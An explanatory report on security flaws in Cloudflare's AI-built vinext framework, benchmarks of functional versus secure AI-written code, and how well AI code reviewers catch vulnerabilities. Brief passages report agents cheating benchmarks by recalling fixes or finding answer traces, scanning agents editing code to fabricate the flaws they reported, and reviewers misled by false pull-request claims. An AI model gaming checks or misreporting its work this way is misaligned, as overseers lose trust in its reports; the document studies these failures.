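The most serious bug Hacktron found also required two users. vinext was supposed to keep each request's details separate, but the method it used wasn't available on Workers, so every request wrote to the same place in memory. If Alice's request paused to wait for data, Bob's could overwrite her details, and hers would then resume with his session cookie. The tests never triggered the bug because they sent one request at a time, and a trial release with few visitors might not have triggered it either.

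### Why the ported tests were not enough

The flaw cubic found was simpler. In Next.js 16, developers can put a login check in a function named `proxy`. For sites that used the older of Next.js's two systems for organising pages, vinext's production build looked only for a default function or one named `middleware`. When it found neither, it served pages without the check. The development version did run `proxy`, so a developer could see the login check work, then release the site without it and get no error message.

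Sanglé-Ferrière traces this to how the tests were chosen. The project decided which features vinext had and then ported the matching Next.js tests. It never ported a separate group of Next.js tests for a middleware file that lacks the required function, because other tests seemed to cover middleware already. The unported tests don't specifically target the name `proxy`, but to pass them in a production build, vinext would have had to stop with an error whenever it found no function it recognised. That error would have made the silent bypass visible.

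He also argues that the model's training data couldn't have covered `proxy`, because Next.js 16 came out after most models' training data ends. This seems inconsistent with his own account, in which the model handled the function correctly in the development version. A more likely explanation is that vinext had separate code for development and production, and only the development code was right.

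Finding every omission would mean going through more than 365 directories of Next.js tests. Even porting every test would miss the caching rule, if Hacktron is right that no test covers it. Developers also seldom write tests for mistakes that their own design makes unlikely. For example, a framework that decodes each address once has little need for a test that checks for double decoding. The Next.js suite was good at catching the mistakes that Next.js developers were likely to make, but vinext's different design led to other mistakes.

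Faulkner says the project still depended on the suite, and a reader quoted by InfoQ (2026) remarked that Cloudflare couldn't have built vinext without it. But the suite was much better evidence that a site would work than that it would keep unauthorized users out.

Louis Nyffenegger (2026), who runs the security training company PentesterLab, calls the odd checks in mature software "scars" from past attacks. To recover some of the lost knowledge once a rewrite works, he recommends reading every published vulnerability in the original, finding out how each one worked and turning it into a test. This would have been a small job for vinext, because Next.js had published only 20 security advisories in 2024 and 2025. The tests would still have missed safeguards that never led to an advisory, so he also recommends comparing the two programs and asking whether each difference affects security.

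### Was AI authorship the cause?

Rewrites can lose safeguards whether a person or a model writes them. The chief executive of Vercel called vinext "vibe-coded", meaning that someone built it by accepting a model's output with little reading, which suggests that its flaws arose because a model wrote the code. Nyffenegger's example of a rewrite by people is `url-parse`, a small package for reading web addresses, offered as a lighter alternative to established ones. It reached millions of downloads a week, then had six published vulnerabilities in under two years. Several involved odd addresses that older parsers already handled safely. An analyst writing in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* had spent much of his career advising against big rewrites because they usually throw away years of hidden bug fixes and security patches. Hacktron, which profits from worry about AI-written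 code, says that first versions written by people are just as fragile.

One package and the experience of two commentators are not enough to show that a human team would have made as many mistakes. There is no direct comparison, since Faulkner says several teams, including one at Cloudflare, had tried to build a replacement for Next.js and none had succeeded. Not every flaw in vinext came from hidden knowledge. By default, vinext skipped middleware for addresses beginning with `/api`, through which programs exchange data with a site, while Next.js runs middleware on those addresses unless the developer excludes them. This was an ordinary mistake that testing missed, although a single request to a protected `/api` address would have revealed it.

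Next.js itself has also had serious vulnerabilities. The framework's blog, Next.js (2026), reports 6 security advisories in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 17 November. Of the 51, 43% concerned code at least three years old, most of which people must have written without coding agents. Another 30% concerned code less than a year old, and the team says it now uses AI to produce features faster. The blog doesn't give the amount of code of each age, so these percentages can't show whether the newer code is less safe.

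Some of these vulnerabilities closely resemble those in vinext:

- Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* lists 12 advisories disclosed together in May 2026. Three describe ways around middleware, and three describe attacks that put a wrong response in a cache.
- The fix for one of those ways around middleware didn't work in sites built with Turbopack, Next.js's own build tool, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-45109* (2026). Similarly, vinext's `proxy` check worked in one build and not in another.
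- CIRCL's *Next.js Affected by Cache Key Confusion for Image Optimization API Routes* records an earlier flaw in how Next.js identified stored responses.

In August, Next.js also patched two critical flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in (The Hacker News, *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). The Next.js developers say many of the year's most serious problems were in outside libraries.

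The team attributes the rising count of flaws mainly to AI tools that make old bugs easier to find. Vercel has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells an AI security reviewer (Help Net Security, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, 2026). The explanation is still plausible, because most of the flaws had been in the code for at least a year. The team also hired the security firm Trail of Bits for a manual audit, which found problems that the team's other methods had missed.

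These records show that such flaws aren't limited to AI-written frameworks, but they don't show that the two frameworks were equally safe. Attackers and researchers have examined Next.js for years, while Hacktron's findings in vinext came from one night of work. Comparing 24 findings with 51 advisories would also be misleading, because one advisory may follow months of work and many findings may share a cause.

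The security flaws owe more to how Cloudflare accepted changes than to whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Merging code whenever functional tests pass would have let in the same double decoding and incomplete cache key from a human author. AI contributed by making it possible to produce a whole framework in a week, before anyone with experience of attacks on Next.js had examined it. The model may also have made more security mistakes than a skilled person would have, but we can't tell from this case. Finding out would take experiments that check the same code for both function and security.

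### Fixes and the release of version 1.0

Cloudflare began patching the flaws within days, before Hacktron had sent its report. Hacktron says that the problems were fixed, but that nobody acknowledged the report on the channels it used. cubic submitted a fix for the `proxy` flaw, which led to two more patches.

By late April, vinext had also changed its *Agent Guidelines* to require AI agents to search the Next.js tests before writing any feature or fix. The developers admit in the guidelines that they had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js" because agents or people had skipped this step. The guidelines also name four server files that handle requests in parallel and tell agents to check all of them for the same bug, which addresses the kind of mistake behind the `proxy` flaw. Three sets of automatic checks must pass before a merge, and agents may not override them. The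 listed merge steps still don't include a person's approval.

*Confession Density Isn't Bug Density*, by the pseudonymous bug hunter MarisollieNULL, offers some evidence that the code improved. MarisollieNULL read the guidelines in May, took the admissions as a sign that bugs would be easy to find, and sent about 30 requests to four vinext test sites. They tried several kinds of attack, including one that had worked on Next.js, and found nothing that would earn a reward. The code now cited past security advisories beside its defences, and dozens of tests named the Next.js tests they came from. MarisollieNULL acknowledges that 30 requests are far from a full audit, but an outsider looking for flaws had good reason to report any they found.

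A reimplementation can leave out the original's flaws as well as its safeguards. When the 12 advisories for React and Next.js appeared in May, Cloudflare's own assessment was that none of them affected the latest version of vinext, because it lacked some of the features involved and removed certain internal headers from incoming requests.

The first beta arrived in July, about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*. By late August, Cloudflare recommended vinext in its *Next.js* guide as the default way to run Next.js sites on Workers, although vinext was still in beta and the company advised developers to check compatibility first. On its *OpenNext adapter* page, Cloudflare told existing users of OpenNext, which vinext's README had once recommended for production, to switch to vinext when they could. Version 1.0 followed on 28 September,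 more than seven months after the first commit. In *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026), Cloudflare calls it "production-ready" and says the release brings an automated testing pipeline.

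## Benchmarks that test the same code for function and for security

The flaws in vinext came to light because outsiders went looking for them, and a single project can't show how often working AI-written code is insecure. Researchers measure this with benchmarks that run two sets of tests on the same code: functional tests, and security tests that try particular kinds of attack. For a team that merges code when the functional tests pass, the most useful figure is

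share secure = (tasks that pass both sets) / (tasks that pass the functional tests)

In the benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities, this share is usually around a quarter, so the team can't assume that working code is safe from the attacks tested.

### Feature requests built from old vulnerabilities

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from mistakes that people had made and later fixed. They started with about 20,000 recorded fixes to open-source software and ended with 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. They made each task in four steps:

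1. The researchers went back to the version just before the fix, when the program still had the flaw.
2. An AI agent deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, without mentioning security.
4. The project's earlier tests became the functional tests, and the tests that its developers had added with the fix became the security tests.

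The researchers then ran both sets of tests on a version of the code with a known flaw and on a fixed version. The flawed version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. So each task's security tests had already caught one real flaw.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. It asks for the function `verify_password`, which compares the password a visitor types with a scrambled copy in the database. The scrambling is deliberately slow, to make guessing expensive. Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners log in through another service. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that handled these cases as follows:

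| Login attempt | Secure version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Account exists, wrong password | Refuses slowly | Refuses slowly |
| No such account | Refuses slowly | Refuses slowly |
| Account exists but has no usable password | Refuses slowly | Refuses at once |

All three attempts end in a refusal, so tests that check only the answer pass. But an attacker who times the replies can tell from a quick refusal that the account exists, and can then target its owner with fake emails. The secure version prevents this by doing the slow calculation anyway and ignoring the result. A reviewer who didn't know about the timing attack would think the extra calculation was unnecessary.

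Zhao and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in three agent programs, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent produced working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 21% of its working solutions were secure. Across all 12 combinations of model and agent program, the share of working solutions that were secure ranged from 14% to 41%.

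The models that were better at writing working code were not better at making it secure. On tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's, although Gemini solved far fewer tasks overall.

### Attacks on running programs

BaxBench, also from 2025, doesn't depend on past mistakes. Each of its 392 tasks combines one of 28 descriptions of a backend (the part of a web service that runs on a server) with one of 14 programming frameworks. Experts wrote exploits (working attacks), which the benchmark runs against each finished program. For a service that converts ZIP archives, for instance, the tests check whether an attack can reveal a secret or overwrite files on the server. A successful exploit proves there is a flaw, however the code is organised.

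*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) ran the strongest models of October 2026 on BaxBench. Closed models wrote correct and secure backends for 56% to 59% of the tasks. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so for 40% to 52%. On the remaining tasks, the programs either didn't work or worked but were insecure.

The results are much worse in a newer benchmark. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks: filling in the affected functions, writing the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among the six tested and also helped write the tests.

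The researchers rewrote the security tests for the public vulnerabilities because many of the existing tests only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by writing the right comment. The new tests attack the running program. The researchers checked these tests by pasting the lines of the real fix into the flawed program as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and kept only the tasks where the program still failed the security tests.

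These are the results from October 2026, with one attempt at each of the 450 tasks:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

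Kimi K3 wrote working code for the most tasks but secure code for the fewest. In one task, it had to write a feature that imports settings from YAML files, a common text format. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found that a corrupt upload would be reported as a success, and fixed that. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a YAML parser that, by default, creates any Java object the file names. An uploaded file could therefore create files on the server or make the server contact an attacker's machine. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed the security tests. Kimi tested its code carefully, but none of its 33 checks used a hostile file.

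Pass rates varied widely with the type of flaw. Averaged over the six models, 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory errors passed both the functional and the security tests. For server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf, 3 of 126 attempts passed both, and for flaws that expose private information, 1 of 144 did.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to what the programmer needs to know. Checking that a list isn't empty before reading from it is part of writing a loop well, but deciding which files a server may read for a stranger requires a policy that the code doesn't contain. In one task, the agent had to restore a group of settings, including a password, in Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. All six models followed the style of the neighbouring settings, so Syft printed the password in reports that people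 publish. A human reviewer could easily miss this too, but one who knew where the reports went would have a reason to object.

### Newer models and the insecure remainder

Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* introduced a public ranking of new models on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security scans, so it gains when AI-written code looks dangerous. Scores also depend on the agent program. In Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, Not Codex*, the same model produced working code for 87.2% of tasks in one program and 61.5% in another. The table below therefore compares successive Claude models in one program, Claude Code. The first three rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* and the last from the post about GPT-5.5.

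| Model | Scored | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 February 2026 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 87.2% | 20.1% | 67.1% | 23% |

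Security improved, and with Opus 4.7 it improved a lot. But the newer models also produced working, insecure code on more tasks, because they failed the functional tests less often. A team that merges whatever passes those tests would have accepted far more vulnerable features from Opus 4.7 than from Sonnet 4.

I wouldn't put much weight on differences of two or three points. Endor Labs has revised its scoring, and one result for Opus 4.6 in another agent program rose from 7.8% to 11.2% between two versions of the ranking. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at first seemed to do very well, but some of the new scores were inflated, partly because agents had cheated by finding traces of the answer in their working files or remembering the published fix. The large gap between function and security scores remained after the correction.

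The gap may have narrowed since then. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 led the ranking on both measures, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*. In October, *Beyond Passing Tests* found that frontier models' pass rates on SusVibes were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests, compared with a gap of about 67 points for Opus 4.7. Part of that improvement could come from changes to the tests, since Zhao and colleagues revised or dropped some that had wrongly rejected secure solutions.

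### Reminders, hints and self-review

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works, without and with the reminder | Works and is secure, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
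| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the models, the one-sentence reminder raised the secure rate by 15 to 22 points with almost no loss of working code. Any team that uses agents should include something like it. The improvement also shows that these models can often avoid a flaw but don't do so unless asked. Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were insecure. The reminder hardly helped with exposed information or forged requests, where the model would have had to work out the policy itself.

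Zhao and colleagues had less success with more elaborate hints. Their main results already included a general security reminder. On top of it, they had Claude Sonnet 4 either choose the relevant weaknesses from a list before writing any code, or told it exactly which type of weakness the task involved. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results were:

| Instructions | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
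|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 of 186 | 22 of 186 |
| Model chooses likely weaknesses | 93 of 186 | 27 of 186 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 of 186 | 28 of 186 |

When the model chose the weaknesses itself, it gained five secure solutions and lost 13 working ones. Gains this small could be due to chance. The small benefit from naming the weakness is more surprising, since a human developer would probably find that useful. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of such hints.

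The code already in a project can matter more than the prompt. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the nearby code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 points. Success meant only that the project compiled and a known attack input didn't crash it, so the experiment measures security much better than function. A second experiment used full functional tests, and its neighbouring programs were separate from the one the agent had to write. The drop there was only 3.4 points,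 compared with having no neighbouring programs.

In the C and C++ projects, a warning not to copy bugs and a general security reminder each reduced the gap, but neither closed it. An instruction to follow the project's existing style widened it, though the instruction is normal and in most respects good. A team that wants agents to imitate its code therefore has an extra reason to fix old vulnerabilities first.

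Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Self-review would therefore catch many of these mistakes, though it requires another request to the model. The agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would raise false alarms about safe code. A different model might find some of the flaws they missed. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote a secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks, while the best single model did so for 113. But avoiding a flaw and noticing it in another model's code are different skills, and no model solved the other 252 tasks securely.

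### Hard tasks and missing human scores

These benchmarks can't be used to estimate what fraction of all AI-written code is insecure. Every SusVibes task concerns a feature that somebody once implemented insecurely. Wu and colleagues selected more narrowly, favouring public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The much better results on BaxBench suggest that this selection affects scores, though BaxBench's tasks differ in other ways too. Most everyday changes give an attacker less to exploit than a login function or a file importer does.

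The scores also don't show whether AI writes more or less secure code than people. The original human code would score zero on SusVibes' security tests, but that is because the researchers chose tasks where it had failed. A fair comparison would give the same requests, under similar time limits, to programmers who had never seen the projects. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues did this.

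For every task in both benchmarks, the researchers confirmed that the original human-written program passed the functional tests despite its flaw. As with vinext, a team relying on those tests would have merged the flaw whether a person or an AI had written the code.

The models were probably trained on many of these open-source projects, which also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model can pass a security test by reproducing a memorized fix instead of working one out. Endor Labs now excludes some tasks from its score and treats a pass on any of them as a reason to check for memorization. Models can also memorize the flaw. Security experts who examined 20 failed attempts by each model for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original vulnerable code. Both problems would affect a company's private code less.

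The security tests can pass insecure code and reject secure code. They cover only the flaws that the test writers had in mind, so the true share of secure code is probably lower than the tables suggest. A test can also require one particular fix and reject another that is just as safe. Five software experts who checked SusVibes found this fault in 6.5% of the security tests, and another 44.0% might have rejected some unusual but secure solutions. The experts rewrote the tests where they could.

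In a few tasks, the request is arguably at fault. The Syft request stated that the restored settings, including the password, would appear in the tool's reports, and did not specify how to label each one. It was natural to read this as an instruction to print the password. A programmer given the same request might have asked whether the password should be there, but the agents had to finish the task without asking anyone.

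## What AI reviewers catch and miss

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and reports possible defects. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that coding agents can often recognise flaws in code they have just written, so a review step could catch many of the flaws that functional tests miss. Review is harder in everyday use, because most changes contain no serious flaw and nobody tells the reviewer which ones do.

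### From a diff to a list of findings

The simplest reviewers receive only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. OpenAI introduced an early AI code critic, CriticGPT, in June 2024 to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT influenced the reviewer OpenAI later built into its coding agent, Codex, but was meant for simpler tasks and didn't suit practical use. The Codex reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

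Reading the diff may not be enough to find a bug. After one change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a function expected its callers to identify a table of data by one numbering scheme. A caller that the change didn't touch still used another scheme, so the function could open the wrong table. A reviewer could find the fault only by reading that unchanged caller.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave most of their reviewing agents typical instructions. The agent should start with the changed functions, follow the code that calls them, and look for broken assumptions about sizes, ownership and error handling. It should not conclude that code is safe because its author meant it to be. For each problem, it must give the location, a way to reach the fault and the effect on security.

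Some systems then filter the findings. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. This agent has different instructions and can't report findings of its own, so its only job is to test the first agent's. Cloudflare says this removes false alarms that the first agent would miss if it checked its own work. Bun's reviewing agents worked in separate contexts for a similar reason.

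### Recall, precision and ignored warnings

Two measures describe a reviewer's accuracy:

recall = real defects it reports / all real defects

precision = correct findings / all findings

Suppose that a team's next 100 pull requests contain ten serious defects, and that a developer needs ten minutes to check each finding. Two invented reviewers might perform like this:

| | Noisy reviewer | Selective reviewer |
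|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms | 72 | 5 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 10% | 50% |
| Time to check every finding | 13 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The noisy reviewer is better only if developers check everything it reports. Once they notice that nine findings in ten are wrong, they may start to skim. If they properly check only a quarter of the findings, they will fix two defects on average, while a team that trusts the selective reviewer fixes five.

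For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall. They want the value of each finding to be as high as possible, where

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves two hours, checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A finding is then worth reporting if it has at least a 15% chance of being correct. If a correct finding instead saves 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. A team that handles payments can therefore reasonably accept far more false alarms than a team that maintains an internal report, as long as someone still checks the findings.

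### Benchmarks with known defects

To measure recall, researchers need changes whose defects they already know. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 bugs that people later fixed in open-source Python projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The best systems tested caught about a third, even after the researchers had used a model to remove bugs that a reviewer couldn't have inferred from the code.

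Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught only 8.1% of the known bugs, although the benchmark rated 78.0% of its comments useful. The benchmark counts sensible remarks about style as useful, so its measure is much more generous than precision. A team that judged the tool by how reasonable its comments sounded would greatly underestimate how many bugs it missed.

The strongest model in that test was GPT-5.2, and newer models are much better, at least on security flaws. Yang and colleagues collected 265 real changes to nine large projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes introduced a vulnerability, and a few tried to fix one and failed. In most cases the researchers confirmed the flaw with an attack that failed on the code before the change, worked after it, and failed again after the later repair. Eight models then reviewed each change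 without any hint about the flaw, and reviewed a repaired version separately.

| Model | Flaws correctly explained | Findings per flawed change | Repaired changes with any finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 59.6% |
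| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 75.8% |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the judge, which could bias the results, but an older model's verdicts matched its verdicts on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings.

The benchmark doesn't measure precision, because a finding about a repaired change may describe a real problem other than the one that was repaired. Still, each of the four best models reported findings on more than four in five repaired changes, so a team using one of them would need a person or a tool to decide which findings should block a merge.

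In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program holding the address of memory that it would later free. All eight agents reported something about the file, but four said that the program failed to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite fault, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A developer who investigated might still find the real flaw, so the strict scoring may understate how much these reports would help a person. The scoring is fairer when another agent repairs whatever the report describes.

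On average, the models caught 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors. They also did worse when a flaw involved more files, catching 69.6% of flaws that a reviewer could understand from one file but only 38.5% of those that took five or more. They are therefore probably more likely to miss flaws like vinext's double decoding, which involved several files.

Giving an AI reviewer more context doesn't always help. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, and they caught 15–31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Every model did worse when it received whole files and related code as well as the diff. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but Kumar gave the models a fixed bundle of text, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed and run the code. Cloudflare's engineers also get better results from many agents with narrow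 questions than from one that reads everything.

Reviews that continue over several rounds are harder still. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that existing review tools have low recall when the evidence for a defect builds up across a discussion and several code revisions.

### How many comments led to changes

In real projects nobody has a complete list of defects, so researchers count how often developers act on a comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by an AI agent ended with its first comment.

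*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 tools and found that results varied widely. Developers were more likely to change the code after short comments that included a code snippet, and after reviews that someone had started manually. Whether people had asked for the work seems to matter here, as with Bloomberg's merge rates.

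OpenAI reports a much higher rate for its Codex reviewer, which checks every pull request inside the company. Pull request authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. But OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the authors often used Codex to make the change, so some may have passed the comment to an agent without thinking much about it. OpenAI also says that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no numbers.

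These rates are only a rough guide to precision. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or accept a wrong one because the edit looks harmless. The rates don't measure recall, because a missed defect produces no comment.

### Cloudflare's scanning pipeline

Cloudflare goes further than a pull request reviewer can by scanning whole repositories, and it uses one model to discover flaws and another to check them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that had covered 128 repositories by June. A finding goes through these steps:

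1. An agent maps the program and decides what an attacker might try.
2. Other agents each look for one kind of flaw. Before reporting anything, an agent must state who the attacker is and what protection the flaw breaks.
3. Ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist. An agent then tries to disprove the finding.
4. A different model merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the running service.
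5. An agent prepares a fix and runs a test that must fail before the fix and pass after it. A person reviews the fix before anyone merges it.

Cloudflare requires each confirmed finding to have a working demonstration that runs on the original code. It added this rule partly because agents sometimes edited the program to make their attack work, then reported the flaw they had created.

| Stage | Findings |
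|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

The filtering clearly saves people a lot of reading. But models made most of these decisions, and the post doesn't include the number of the 7,245 findings that engineers confirmed, so readers can't calculate precision from the table.

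Cloudflare doesn't claim a recall figure either, because nobody knows how many flaws its code contains. A single run of the original version of its system found only about half of the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Repeated runs of the full system still find new bugs. A scan of a complex repository can take hours, and the longest took just over 14, so Cloudflare doesn't run one for each pull request.

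### Shared blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps only as far as it catches what the first one missed. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 defects. If their misses are independent, the second catches 24 of the 40 that the first missed, and 16 escape. If they tend to miss the same defects, the second might catch only 20% of those 40, and 32 escape. In general,

share that escapes = (1 − first reviewer's recall) × (1 − second's recall on what the first missed)

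Each reviewer has a recall of 60% in both cases, so a team can't tell from their separate scores how well they will work together.

In Yang and colleagues' results, models missed the same flaws more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Grok 4.6 missed 58 of the 265 flaws. GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 between them caught 31 of those 58, or 53%, compared with about 94% expected from independent misses. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, while fewer than one would be expected with independent misses.

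Yang and colleagues can't say why the misses overlap so much. The models may have learned from similar data, or some flaws may be hard for any reviewer to find. The judge may also have wrongly rejected the same kind of answer from several models. Under either of the first two explanations, a team would have the same number of undetected defects, but if the flaws are hard to find, a human reviewer may miss them too.

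Studies outside code review suggest that similarity between models is part of the explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

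Kim and colleagues also show how this misleads a model that grades another model's answers. If both would give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. An AI reviewer could approve a faulty change in the same way, because it would have made the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

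OpenAI's Codex also uses one model to write and review code. In one test, the reviewer found a larger share of known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the result doesn't prove that the reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes the writer makes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code but are watching for signs that the model learns to avoid its own checks.

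Combining models catches more flaws. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.6 alone caught 78.1% of the flaws, and together with GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 it would have caught 89.8%. But adding Claude Opus 5.5 would have raised the total by only three flaws, and the other four models by just one more. The three leading models also produced almost ten findings per change between them, counting duplicates.

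Using the same model in a different way can also catch some of the remaining flaws. Anthropic's security review program raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the tasks it completed, and found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary review. It cost about ten times as much per change and produced more than three times as many findings. OpenAI's equivalent lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported no flaws at all. So a product sold for security review is not necessarily better at it than a general coding agent.

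### Reviewers that believe what they read

Many review tools show the model a pull request's title and description, which can explain what the change should do but can also influence the verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and varied the information around it. They named a senior security engineer or a new junior developer as the author, worded the task in a reassuring or alarming way, or added an earlier verdict that the code was safe or vulnerable.

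All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The wording of the task had the largest average effect, followed by the earlier verdict and the author's reputation. Alarming information made the models more likely to report a flaw in both safe and vulnerable code, but no better at telling the two apart. When the code was vulnerable, they often couldn't identify the real flaw.

Specific false claims about the code can be more dangerous than a general impression. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models a C or C++ function together with notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others falsely listed an existing check as missing. When a note listed a check as missing, the models tended to look for it and find it. They were much more likely to accept a note that listed a missing check as present, and these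 notes lowered their detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations.

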